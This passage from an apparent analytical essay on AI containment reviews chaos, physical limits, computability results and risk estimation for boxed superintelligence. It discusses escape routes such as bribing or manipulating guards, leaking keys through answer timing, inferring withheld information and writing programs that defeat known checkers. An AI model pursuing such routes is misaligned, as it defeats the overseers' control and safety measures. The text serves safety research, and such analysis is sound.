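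Better equipment helps very little. The ball's path can be predicted for about four bounces if the launcher is accurate to a tenth of a millimetre, and for about 12 if it is a million times more accurate, or to about the width of an atom. Heninger treats that width as a limit set by quantum mechanics, which is too strict for a steel ball weighing about 80 grams. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle alone would allow a precision of roughly 10<sup>-17</sup> m, but even that would extend the prediction only to about 22 bounces.

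### Planning without the prediction

This limit on predicting the ball applies to every mind, but a player may not need to predict the ball to play well. Heninger points out that professionals catch the ball on the flippers and then aim for a ramp that scores well and returns the ball to them. This keeps the ball away from the chaotic part of the table.

Commenters on a LessWrong copy of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* made the same reply. One pointed out that people cope with the weather partly by finding ways to handle whatever comes. Another said that an AI asked for a plan would choose one that did not depend on predicting unpredictable things. This seems right, since people have travelled to the Moon despite living in the same chaotic world.

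Chaos rules out some plans. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) describes a story people sometimes tell about a boxed AI. The AI says something that makes its guard use a slightly different tone with the next person he meets. This starts a chain of events that no human could follow, ending with factories that can kill everyone. No intelligence could plan this, because a small error along the way would grow until it swamped the plan. An assessor can dismiss this scenario but must still consider that the AI might offer the guard money, since a bribe does not depend on his exact tone of voice.

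It is also harder to rule out what a system could do if it can watch what happens and correct its course. Chaotic systems respond strongly to small pushes, which makes them easier to steer for a controller that can keep pushing. AI Impacts gives the example of weather control, which would need new adjustments every day. If the controller lost contact, the weather would soon diverge from the plan. Designers can use this dependence on feedback, because a system that sends one message and never learns its effect has much less power over events than one that sees the results and can send another.

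Heninger and Johnson hope that chaos also protects people from manipulation, since individual neurons and small neural networks in the brain can behave chaotically. AI Impacts argues that where a brain is chaotic, even the best possible copy would stop matching it within about a second. If so, an AI could not try a thousand messages on a simulated guard and send the one that worked.

That would give only some protection, because people manipulate each other without simulating neurons. Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its exact path is not. A manipulator may need only a message that works on most people. Heninger and Johnson also say it is unsettled whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic. AI Impacts had not yet looked at how well the most capable human brainwashing works, which it calls the obvious check.

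### Does extra intelligence help with long-range plans?

Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, apply a similar argument to strategy. They expect AI to surpass people at tasks whose results someone can check fairly soon, such as engineering or writing software. But they argue that longer-term plans depend more on events nobody can predict, so a cleverer planner has less of an advantage over someone using simple rules of thumb. They conclude that a company with a human chief executive and AI engineers could compete with a company run entirely by AI.

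Barak and Edelman's evidence includes the scores of Swedish men on tests taken when they entered the army. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, while the heads of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 above and mayors about 0.6. They argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above average.

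The scores only weakly support that conclusion. A company may choose its head for charisma or contacts as well as intelligence, and few people are strong in all three, so average scores would be modest even if every extra point of intelligence made a chief executive better. The scores also come only from humans, so they show little about a system far outside the human range. AI Impacts thinks Barak and Edelman have shown the advantage to be smaller than people might expect, but not close to zero.

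Commenting on the LessWrong version of Barak and Edelman's essay, Vanessa Kosoy objected that they misapply chaos theory. The theory's central result concerns systems that stay within a bounded range of states, such as the weather, whereas wealth and technology have kept growing. Barak replied that one can separate a steady trend, which simple rules predict well, from noise that nobody can predict over the long run. This is a reasonable defence of simple forecasts, but it doesn't show that a clever inventor couldn't change the trend.

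The more important point for confinement is that an AI may not need a long-range plan to escape. Another commenter pointed out that an AI with no advantage at long plans would use short ones, where it does have an advantage. Barak's reply to Kosoy strengthens this objection, because he describes hacking as a well-specified task with verifiable results, which is the kind of task at which he and Edelman expect AI to excel.

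A reader of the original blog post pointed out that an AI needs only one long-range plan that works. The argument therefore has to show that no such plan exists, and general remarks about chaos cannot show that. Barak and Edelman also suggest using AI tools to produce far more software with a mathematical proof that it meets its specification. This suggestion is more useful to people who build containers, and it is a good one even if Barak and Edelman are wrong about chief executives.

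### Intelligence, knowledge and control

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) separates intelligence, accessible knowledge and control, which people often combine when they call a system capable. If two systems get the same information and computing budget and each produces a list of hypotheses, the more intelligent system is the one whose hypotheses pass testing more often. Accessible knowledge is everything relevant that a system can read with its initial permissions, without running experiments or breaking into anything. Control is the set of actions it can carry out.

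Archimedes shows why the difference matters. Luuk thinks Archimedes was as brilliant as Einstein, but Archimedes could not have discovered relativity because he had no algebraic notation, no calculus, and no results from the Michelson–Morley experiment on the speed of light. By contrast, a ruler of ordinary ability who inherits an army and a police force has great control and can do enormous harm while understanding very little.

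Luuk writes a system's effect on the world as *IKC* + *KC* + *C*, where *I*, *K* and *C* are scores from 0 to 1 for intelligence, knowledge and control. If knowledge and control are both 0.1, raising intelligence from 0 to 1 increases the total only from 0.11 to 0.12. If control is zero, so is the total. The formula therefore builds in the priority that Luuk gives to control. He presents it as an accounting device, not a measured law.

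His speed limit is more interesting. Picture a system searching through a pool of hypotheses, of which a fraction *r* are productive. Its intelligence is a number *b* between 0 and 1. With probability *b* it picks the best productive hypothesis, and otherwise it picks at random, which succeeds with probability *r*. Its overall chance of success at each step is therefore *b* + (1 − *b*)*r*. If a stronger system has intelligence *b*<sub>1</sub> and a weaker one has *b*<sub>2</sub>, the stronger one finds productive hypotheses faster by a factor of:

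*M* = [*b*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − *b*<sub>1</sub>)*r*] / [*b*<sub>2</sub> + (1 − *b*<sub>2</sub>)*r*]

With *b*<sub>1</sub> = 0.9 and *b*<sub>2</sub> = 0.1, *M* is about 1.7 if half the pool is productive, because even the weaker system soon finds something by luck. At *r* = 0.1, *M* is 0.91/0.19, or about 4.8. As *r* approaches zero, luck stops helping and *M* rises towards 0.9/0.1 = 9, so the stronger system is never more than nine times as fast, however hard the search becomes.

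Luuk then ran 3,000 simulations. In each one, an agent worked through 100 real hypotheses, some of which it could test only after confirming others. The harder scenarios added 900 useless ones. In a digital setting, where tests are quick, the weaker agent took about 90 units of time to make all the progress it could, and the stronger one took 10.5, making it 8.6 times as fast.

Next, Luuk put authorisation steps on ten hypotheses that many others depended on. Each step took twenty times as long as an ordinary test. The weaker agent now needed 146 units and the stronger one 51.5, so the stronger agent's advantage fell from 8.6-fold to 2.8-fold. In a physical setting, where every test took a hundred times as long as in the digital one, authorisation steps reduced the advantage from 8.9-fold to 5.5-fold.

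Luuk concludes that these steps slow down a superintelligent system disproportionately. This is true in relative terms, because the stronger agent took 4.9 times as long as before and the weaker one only 1.6 times. But the steps added about 41 units to the stronger agent's time and 56 to the weaker agent's. Much of the fall in the ratio between their times comes from adding similar amounts to a small number and a large one. For an overseer who wants time to react, the 41 units matter more than the ratio.

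The simulated agents can also get past an authorisation step only by waiting, so the simulation assumes the third premise of the confinement argument, that each block will hold. The drop from 8.6 to 2.8 shows how much delay a barrier could cause if it holds, but not whether a real barrier would hold. Luuk discusses the objection that every complex system has a flaw that a superintelligence would find, and accepts that control will ultimately fail if this is true. He replies that the superintelligence would also need the information and permissions to exploit the flaw, and would have to act before people responded. Whether it could do so depends on the particular system's design.

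### Strategies that are missing from the pool

The limit of nine is less reassuring than it sounds because Luuk chose the values of *b* behind it, 0.9 for a superintelligent agent and 0.1 for a regular one. Nobody has measured *b* for a person or an AI. With his weakest agent, whose *b* is 0.0009, the same formula gives a limit of 1,000.

A bigger problem is the formula's assumption that both systems search the same pool of hypotheses and that the pool's mix stays the same. The simulations relax this a little, since agents remove the hypotheses they have tested and unlock others as they learn. Luuk offers the unlocking as a small-scale version of an AI improving itself. But every hypothesis an agent can unlock existed in the simulation from the start, and the stronger agent finishes at about the same level as the others, only sooner.

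An 11th-century householder who wants to cool her house might have thick walls, shade and river water among her options. A visitor from the future also has the air conditioner. No ratio of search speeds, such as nine times as fast, describes his advantage, because she would never find the air conditioner by searching her own options. If her chance of picking it is zero, the formula divides by zero. The model therefore assumes away strategies outside human concepts, which are the ones that matter in strong uncontainability.

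Luuk grants that *b* leaves out parts of intelligence such as abstraction and learning from one problem how to solve another. He argues that they could make little difference, because an agent that always made the best immediate choice was at most 1.12 times as fast as the one with *b* = 0.9. But that agent chose only from the hypotheses Luuk had given it.

Luuk calls a different assumption the model's strongest, that a more intelligent system cannot make each test any quicker. The model also allows only one hypothesis per test, and Luuk expects that more informative tests would reduce the number needed only by a constant factor. A familiar puzzle suggests the reduction could be larger. If one bottle in 1,000 is contaminated, a laboratory that tests them singly may need 999 tests. But if it numbers the bottles in binary and, for each of the ten digits, mixes samples from all the bottles with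 a 1 in that place, testing the ten mixtures identifies the contaminated bottle. The same method needs only twenty tests for a million bottles.

The laboratory can run all of these tests at once but must still wait for them to finish. If contamination takes a week to show up in any test, even the best design takes a week. An assessor can rely on that minimum if the chemistry sets it, but not if it only reflects the test people have invented so far, because a more capable system might find a faster one.

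### Limits from physics

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop past the human level, lists limits that would apply even to a superintelligence. Information cannot travel faster than light. Erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy, known as the Landauer limit, and a finite space with finite energy can hold only a finite amount of information. Moving and building things takes time and energy, and measurements are never perfectly precise. The report also lists limits from logic and from the difficulty of computation.

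Genewein and colleagues add that these limits rarely settle whether a superintelligence could do a particular task, such as curing ageing or simulating a human brain. One reason is that many of the limits are very loose. At room temperature, the Landauer limit would let a one-megawatt data centre erase about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> bits a second. This limit applies to any intelligence running there, but it is too high to be reassuring.

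A limit can also be exact but irrelevant to safety. Provably perfect chess would take an impossibly large search, so no superintelligence will play it. Chess programs still beat every human, because good approximations need far less computation. Ruling out a dangerous ability this way would require showing that even a good approximation is out of reach. Genewein and colleagues say that theorists know much less about the limits of approximation, and that for many problems, running an approximation may be the only way to find out how good it can be.

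AIXI is a mathematical ideal of a learner that considers every computable explanation of what it has observed and gives more weight to simpler ones. Nobody can build it, because no computer can perform the calculations it requires. But no learner makes fewer prediction errors from the same data, on average across all computable worlds with the same extra weight on simpler ones. AIXI therefore sets an upper limit on how much any system can learn from what it has seen. That limit is high, but even AIXI cannot predict the toss of a fair coin better than chance.

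### Which bounds can a safety case use?

An assessor can sort these limits by asking whether a good new idea could overcome them. A new idea might well help a system predict something that human experts cannot, but no idea will help it send two bits through a device that passes only one.

| Proposed bound | What it rests on | Use in a safety case |
|---|---|---|
| The answers carry one bit a day | The design of the device | Strong, if the timing of the answers and other channels carry nothing extra |
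| The system cannot work out a random key | The key has no connection to anything the system can observe | Strong, while that remains true |
| A particular reaction takes a week | Measured chemistry | Strong for that reaction, but not for other ways to get the same result |
| Nobody can follow the pinball past a couple of dozen bounces | Geometry and limits on measurement | Rules out only plans that need the prediction |
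| Human society is too complicated to predict | Past failures by human experts | Weak |
| A stronger system is at most nine times as fast | Chosen numbers and a shared pool | Weak |

The claim about human society shows how a limit on people can look like a limit on any system. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein considered a study in which experts' long-term political forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers, and concluded that the task was impossible. They may be right about the distant future. But *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) describes a forecasting tournament in which the best participants were more accurate about events 300 days away than the others were about events 100 days away. Weather forecasting relied mostly on guesswork until meteorologists found useful signs to look for. When experts fail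 to predict something, it may be because no useful signs exist or because they have not found them yet.

Estimates of how long research will take have the same weakness. Luuk points out that making a new drug molecule takes days to weeks, testing it for toxicity takes weeks to months, and clinical trials take years. Some of this time is unavoidable, because a side effect that takes a year to appear cannot be observed sooner. But some of it is needed only because regulators require strong evidence before patients take a drug. A system that did not need such strong evidence could skip much of the wait, so a safety case should count only the unavoidable time as a bound.

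Time limits are also least useful in purely digital settings, where confinement most often needs them. Luuk accepts that a system in such a setting can run its experiments at the speed of a computer. The slowness of chemical experiments therefore does not protect a software container. Genewein and colleagues mention AI that found, confirmed and drafted fixes for nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Luuk proposes putting "physics in the loop", for example by requiring a physical key or approval from several people before an important action. The people who approve can still be deceived, but the system cannot complete the action by computation alone.

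A limit on the speed of discovery also doesn't help if the system already knows enough. Luuk calls this case a disaster waiting to happen, because the dangerous equipment exists and only a narrow permission stands in the way. A safety case that relies on slow experiments therefore has to show that the system still needs their results.

### Working out what people withheld

Withholding information is an attractive way to confine an AI because even the best reasoner can't read a document it doesn't have. Bostrom objects to relying on this method, a form of what he calls stunting, because the system may be able to infer what the document says. Luuk replies that physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but detected it only in 2012. In his terms, the prediction became knowledge only when an experiment confirmed it.

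That definition suits science, but a safety case needs a stricter one. The prediction was correct for all 48 years, and anyone with a use for it could have acted on it. A confined system that has correctly guessed how its container works can likewise act on the guess without confirming it first, and the attempt serves as the experiment. The system has a reason to seek confirmation first if an attempt is likely to fail and a failure would alert the guards, but the lack of confirmation hardly matters if it can fail any number of times unnoticed.

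Genewein and colleagues offer a thought experiment that supports Luuk's view. A modern AI model is trained on as much text as today's models get, but the text contains only the scientific knowledge that people had before Newton. They think the model would be very unlikely to reason its way to general relativity. They suspect that current models are good at recombining human concepts but may be unable to form new ones, and that any new concept would have to be checked against the physical world at the speed of experiments.

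Their guess about the pre-Newtonian model may well be right, but a real confined system starts with Newton, Einstein and most of what people have written since. Designers usually withhold only a small part of this very large body of knowledge, and the system can learn a lot about the missing part from the text around it. Mathematics is the clearest case, since a system can derive a missing theorem without experiments. Genewein and colleagues list several recent results of this kind, including a proof by AI that the equations of fluid flow can break down when a suitable outside force acts on the fluid.

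A secret is therefore harder to infer the less it is connected to everything else the system can see. Suppose an engineer tosses a coin 40 times and uses the results as a password. If the system has observed nothing that depends on the tosses, its best guess has about one chance in 1.1 trillion of being right, and more intelligence does not improve the odds. But fire regulations, cable lengths and a remark about the walk to the canteen all carry some information about a building's layout. People who remove the floor plan from the training data may leave all of those in.

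Under Luuk's definition, the system also gains control by learning anything from a file it breaks into, so a limit on knowledge is no stronger than the barriers around the information. For the 40 coin tosses, engineers can guard one short string and limit the number of guesses. To withhold a scientific fact, they would have to find every document from which a better reasoner could derive it, including documents whose relevance they cannot see.

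## What computability theory proves about containment

The limits on knowledge and physics apply to the confined system. Computability theory, the study of what step-by-step procedures can work out, shows that whoever checks the system is also limited, because no procedure can correctly sort every possible program into harmful and harmless. This is a different and much weaker claim than the conclusion some readers have drawn, that nobody can contain an advanced AI.

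### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever, and it can be very hard to tell which. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and acts only if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Suppose it then stops. According to Goldbach's conjecture, no such number exists. Nobody has found one below 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>, but the conjecture remains unproved, so nobody knows whether the program would ever stop. Running it settles the question only if it does stop, because a program that has run for a year might still stop the next day.

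In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a procedure *H* existed, you could use it to write a program *G* that reads the text of any program and checks whether that program would stop when given its own text. *G* then does the opposite, running forever if *H* outputs "it stops" and stopping if *H* outputs "it runs forever". When *G* is given its own text, either output from *H* would be wrong, so *H* cannot exist.

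### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues used this result in a 2016 preprint and a 2021 journal article. Their harming problem asks whether running a program *R* on an input *D* will harm people. They make the checker's job easier by assuming that harm has a precise meaning and that one explicit instruction, HarmHumans, causes it. The proof then goes as follows:

1. Suppose a checker, Harm(*R*, *D*), always finishes and is always right.
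2. Take any program *T* and any input *I*. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs *T* on *I* and then carries out HarmHumans.
3. Running *T* harms nobody, because it is only a calculation with no contact with the outside world. HaltHarm therefore harms people if *T* stops on *I*, and otherwise never reaches the harmful instruction.
4. Use the checker on HaltHarm. Its answer reveals whether *T* stops on *I*.
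5. Since *T* and *I* could be anything, the checker would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that nothing can, so the checker cannot exist.

To extend its argument from harm to containment, the paper assumes that a superintelligent machine can run any program, including HaltHarm. It defines a machine as containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when it would do harm and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy would have to solve the harming problem, so no algorithm can provide it for every case.

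That definition describes a perfect filter, which is not what most people mean by a box. A device that lets through one yes-or-no answer a day limits all programs equally rather than sorting harmful ones from harmless ones, so it would not count as containment here, even if it kept everyone safe. The 2016 abstract calls containment impossible in principle. The 2021 version narrows this to "total containment", which is closer to what the proof supports.

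### What follows, and what does not

The proof shows that for every checker there is some program it gets wrong or never finishes checking. It does not show that some program defeats every checker, or that nobody can prove a particular system safe. Here is a program whose behaviour anyone can verify:

*Read a whole number. If it is even, print "even". Otherwise, print "odd". Stop.*

The program accepts infinitely many inputs, but nobody has to try them. It has no loop, so it always finishes, and it can only print one of two words. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, makes the same point by comparison with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, but people have still proved Pythagoras' theorem. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay for a competition on AI risk, add that people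 make reliable calculators even though no procedure can tell whether an arbitrary program will behave like one.

An example that Alfonseca and colleagues used to show how hard the problem is now supports this reply. A "busy beaver" is the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before stopping, and no general procedure can identify one. Their 2021 article noted that about 40 machines with only five internal states were believed, but not proved, to run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled whether each five-state machine stops, with a computer-checked proof. It used different methods for different machines, which the theorem allows.

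Yampolskiy accepts that people can verify a fixed tic-tac-toe program from its source code, but he thinks safety research should concentrate on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. That priority is reasonable, but the halting problem shows only that no single method can verify every program, not that this particular case is hopeless.

### Rice's theorem and undecidable traits

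In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved a much more general result, now called Rice's theorem. A program can be thought of as a rule that gives an output for each input. No procedure can decide, for every program, whether this rule has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The theorem does not cover properties of the program's text, such as whether it has more than 100 instructions, which you can check by counting them.

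Alfonseca and colleagues apply Rice's theorem to intelligence as well as harm, and conclude that people may be unable to tell when superintelligence has arrived. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, objects that intelligence depends partly on speed. Few people would have been so impressed by ChatGPT if it had taken a year to answer each question. A fast program and a slow one can give the same outputs, so intelligence is not a property of the outputs alone. Rice's theorem covers only properties of the outputs, so it does not settle whether a procedure can detect intelligence.

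Fox thinks the same is true of containment. A program could write a secret into its memory, erase it, and then produce the same harmless output as a program that never touched the secret. Anyone who could watch the memory would learn the secret from the first program but not the second. Whether a program is contained therefore depends on how it runs as well as what it outputs. Fox concludes that it is still an open question whether a general test for containment exists, though he suspects that none does.

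This is a good objection to using Rice's theorem, but it weakens the HaltHarm proof less, because that proof does not need the theorem. It needs only the premise that running *T* harms nobody. Fox's example is a reason to re-examine that premise, because *T* might write secrets where somebody can see them. The proof therefore depends on an assumption about what the outside world can observe.

### Refusing whatever the checker cannot verify

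Iyad Rahwan, one of the paper's authors, says in the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines* that people might not know whether the checker was still working or had stopped in order to contain a harmful AI, which would make the checker unusable. Setting a deadline solves this, because a program that the checker has not cleared by then does not run.

The 2021 article says that the best people can hope for is a small but positive error rate, which is true if the checker must classify every program as safe or harmful. But a checker that may refuse any program it can't prove safe can avoid ever clearing a harmful one, and its only errors are then refusals of safe programs. Linux already uses such a checker, the eBPF verifier, which lets small programs run in the core of the operating system only if it can prove them safe.

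Pérez-Acle proves that any such checker must refuse infinitely many safe programs, and he shows how to write one. The program searches for a proof of its own safety that the checker would accept. If it finds one, it carries out a forbidden action. A reliable checker can never accept such a proof, because the program would then do the forbidden thing. So the search never ends, and the program is safe even though the checker cannot approve it. Pérez-Acle built such programs for four simple checkers, and each program was less than 1,000 characters longer than its checker.

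Such programs may be rare in practice. Pérez-Acle checked all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a simple language, and his methods could determine whether the program would ever perform the forbidden action in 98.2% of cases. The same methods did worse on leaks, determining whether the output depended on a secret in only 42.6% of the programs whose correct classification he knew.

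An AI model is far more complex than a four-instruction program, and a checker that refuses whatever it cannot verify might refuse every model worth running. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that language models with extra memory can, in principle, carry out any computation. They think this makes unpredictability the default assumption unless engineers show otherwise. Refusing every unverified model is safe but may mean forgoing large benefits, and people who want those benefits will be tempted to relax the policy.

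### Real machines are finite

Turing's proof assumes unlimited time and memory, which no real computer has. A machine with *m* bits of memory can be in only 2<sup>*m*</sup> different states. If it runs for that many steps without new input and without doing harm, it must have returned to an earlier state, so it will repeat the same harmless cycle forever. In principle, a checker can therefore always find out whether the machine will do harm by waiting that many steps.

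The wait is impractically long. One kilobyte is 8,192 bits, which can be in about 10<sup>2466</sup> states, while the observable universe contains roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar figure for a simple neural network that always finishes, where checking every input of *L* bits takes 2<sup>*L*</sup> tests.

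Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that reads a program's code, and is right about every program, must sometimes take about as long as running the program would. Suppose programs may run for at most *T* steps. One program runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of whatever the checker predicts. If the checker finishes early enough for the program to do this within *T* steps, its prediction is wrong.

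He tried this on eight checkers, with time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that simulated the program for the full time limit was always right. The other seven, including one that simulated half the allowed steps, were always wrong about the programs written to defeat them.

Again, ordinary programs were much easier to check. Among 2.2 million random programs, about 1.6% were unsafe, and a test of 128 steps missed none of the unsafe ones whose status he could establish. This offers limited reassurance, because random programs are not the reason for confining a system, and a capable system that knew how its checker worked could write a program to defeat it.

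Gumbau Mezquita (2026) objects in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that a proof about one finite machine does not cover every finite machine. A theorem of Boris Trakhtenbrot shows that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary safety condition holds for all finite machines. This matters little to someone assessing a single machine, but it matters more if that machine can rewrite itself, because the version the assessor checked may no longer exist.

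Gumbau Mezquita proves that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can tell for every system whether it will still be safe after its next rewrite. His conclusion that people can certify lasting safety only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing is too strong. A program that prints a number and rewrites itself each night to print the next one never stops changing its behaviour, but anyone can prove that it will only ever print numbers. Designers can also block any rewrite that a checker has not cleared, though this also blocks some harmless improvements.

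### Building systems that people can check

Engineers can choose what to build instead of trying to understand an arbitrary program. CSER argues that they could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines, since the problems people want it to solve are not arbitrary. Melo and colleagues propose starting with a small set of parts proved safe and joining them only in ways that preserve safety. This gives an infinite family of provably safe systems, though most possible programs are outside it.

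They also describe a simpler design in which a "judge" program examines each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default answer. For example, a network that estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat might produce 1.3, which is not a valid probability. A final step that changes anything above 1 to 1 and anything below 0 to 0 guarantees a valid answer, however the network works.

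This is easy because everyone knows what a valid probability looks like. A judge for harm has to recognise every dangerous output, and writing one takes the same foresight as listing every escape route. Default answers also make the system less useful. The guarantee may disappear when the model runs in a loop, as in an AI agent that acts, observes the result and acts again. A judge that approves each step separately may miss their combined effect. Melo and colleagues suggest a fixed limit on the number of steps, which makes a proof about the whole run possible again but rules out longer tasks.

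Alfonseca and colleagues think such restrictions would make a superintelligence useless for problems like epidemics and poverty, because it would need a general programming language and information about the whole world. They may be right, but this is a judgement that does not follow from their theorem, and nobody has proved that curing a disease requires being able to run any program for any length of time.

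### Proving things about the container

Another option is to verify the system that confines the AI instead of the AI itself. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program or device meets a written specification. Unlike a test, the proof covers every input, including ones nobody has imagined. For the device that passes one answer a day, an engineer might prove that the device never sends more than one bit in 24 hours, whatever signals it receives from the AI.

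The proof is correct, but it applies only to the engineer's model of the device. Suppose that model describes what the device sends but not when. If the AI can choose the second at which its answer appears, it has 86,400 possible times each day, and anyone who notes the time receives about 16.4 extra bits. A 128-bit key that should have taken four months to leak could then leak in eight days.

In Pérez-Acle's model, for example, a program keeps a secret if it publishes the same values in the same order whichever of two secrets it holds, regardless of timing. The longest test in his experiments wrongly flagged 5,434 programs as leaking. All of them published the same endless sequence under both secrets, but at different speeds. Someone timing the output could tell the secrets apart, so the test would have been right about these programs if the model had included timing.

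The engineer can fix the clock problem by releasing every answer at noon and adding timing to the model. But the device also uses power, gives off heat and perhaps emits radio signals, and the proof covers these only if the model includes them. The proof may also assume that the chips behave as their manual describes. The safety argument therefore still depends on a completeness claim, in this case that the model includes every way the device can affect the outside world.

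This is still progress. Listing the physical effects of a small device is much easier than listing the plans of a superior mind, and engineers can measure heat and radio signals without knowing what an AI would do with them. But the list can be incomplete, and a more capable system might know of an effect that the engineers do not. The proof also doesn't cover what people do with the answers they receive.

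### When a prediction can change what happens

You tell a friend that she will order tea, and she orders coffee to prove you wrong. The programs that defeat their checkers work in the same way, since each one obtains the prediction and does the opposite. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum try to turn this idea into an argument about a particular intelligent system, which the halting problem cannot provide:

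1. No intelligent system can predict the result of its own deliberation with certainty.
2. If there were an algorithm that predicted whether a sufficiently intelligent system would be safe, the system could use it to predict with certainty those of its own decisions that affect safety.
3. So there is no such algorithm.

They defend the second premise by saying that a safety algorithm would have to be simpler than the system it judges, and that an intelligent system could run anything much simpler than itself. Designers might prevent this by hiding the algorithm or the system's own code from it. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that anyone knows how to do this with a system that learns flexibly.

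The first premise is the weaker one. They admit that they have no first-principles argument for it, only the intuition that you cannot know where a line of reasoning leads without going through it. The intuition is plausible for the exact result. But a chess program that discards illegal moves before choosing can establish, before it starts its search, that it will choose a legal one. Safety may require knowing only limits of this kind. They accept that nobody needs to predict every output, so they would have to show that even the limits on a decision cannot be known in advance.

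A limit can also hold even when the AI knows about it. If the AI learns that the device will pass only one bit today, it can change the bit to make someone's prediction wrong, but it cannot make the device pass a second bit.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also say that their argument does not apply to merely probable predictions. People are often fairly confident, without thinking it over, that they will not have ice cream for dinner. They want any such prediction about an AI to come with a proven margin of error, and they doubt that anyone can supply one. Part of their doubt comes from the good regulator theorem, a 1970 result often summarised as the claim that a good controller must contain a model of what it controls. They infer that a controller for an advanced AI would be about as complicated and dangerous as the AI. That may apply to a controller that must respond to the AI's every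 move, but a fixed barrier, such as a locked door, can hold a person without containing a model of their mind.

Safety cases do not usually promise certainty. A developer might claim that the yearly risk of catastrophe is below one in ten million, and neither the halting problem nor the self-prediction argument rules out a claim about probability. The developer still has to justify that figure, including the risk from effects missing from the model.

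## Putting a probability on what nobody has thought of

A developer who claims a one-in-a-million chance of harm usually gets the figure from a model of the system and its container. The figure doesn't include the risk from any escape route missing from the model. Philosophers, statisticians and economists have tried to reserve some probability for possibilities that nobody has described. Their methods can show that a claimed risk is too low to believe, but they are much worse at producing a better figure.

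### When the argument behind a figure is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert's estimate of a risk holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Let *X* be the harm and *A* the statement that the argument is sound. The expert has estimated P(*X* | *A*), the probability of harm if the argument is sound. The overall probability of harm is:

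P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

Suppose a safety case puts the risk at one in a million. An assessor thinks there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 10% chance of harm if it is. Then:

P(*X*) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001

The risk is about one in a thousand, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the developer reduced the claimed risk to one in a billion without making a flaw any less likely, the total would still be about one in a thousand.

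Nobody has measured the 1% or the 10%, and the answer depends heavily on both. If the chance of harm given a flawed argument is 0.1%, the total falls to about one in 90,000. Ord and colleagues accept that people will rarely have accurate values, but argue that even crude ones can change how we should treat a very low estimate. For the chance of a flaw, they cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the rate of serious flaws is probably higher. But a safety case may be checked more thoroughly than an ordinary paper, which would lower its chance of a serious flaw.

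An argument can be flawed in its theory, its model or its calculation. In 1954 the Castle Bravo nuclear test released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because the designers' model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. A better model could have corrected the prediction using physics they already understood. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because the theory was incomplete. He could not have listed radioactivity as a possible source of error because nobody yet knew that it heats the Earth from within.

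Particle physics offers a closer parallel to a safety case. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State, physicists calculated that it had less than a two-in-a-billion chance per year of producing a dangerous form of matter. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of a mistake somewhere would be 0.3%, which is over a million times the claimed risk.

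The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom found a serious flaw in the argument that it was safe. The argument treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but people could only ever observe a planet that had survived. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and put the risk below one in a trillion per year. Because correcting the flaw did not reveal a larger danger, an assessor needs a reason for assuming that harm is likely when an argument fails.

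Some risk estimates are too low for any argument to support. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, once spoke of probabilities below 10<sup>-40</sup>. For the overall risk to be that low, the chance of a flaw in the argument multiplied by the chance of disaster given a flaw would also have to be below 10<sup>-40</sup>, and no track record of human reasoning could justify that confidence.

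The formula lets an assessor allow for an escape route without describing it, and it remains true however capable the confined system is. But if the argument is flawed, a more capable system can make harm more likely. An omission from a collider's safety report leads to disaster only if nature happens to work in a dangerous way, whereas a system that is trying to get out may look for an omission in its own safety argument and use it. Error rates from physics and medicine therefore offer little guide to P(*X* | not *A*) for such a system.

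### The catch-all hypothesis

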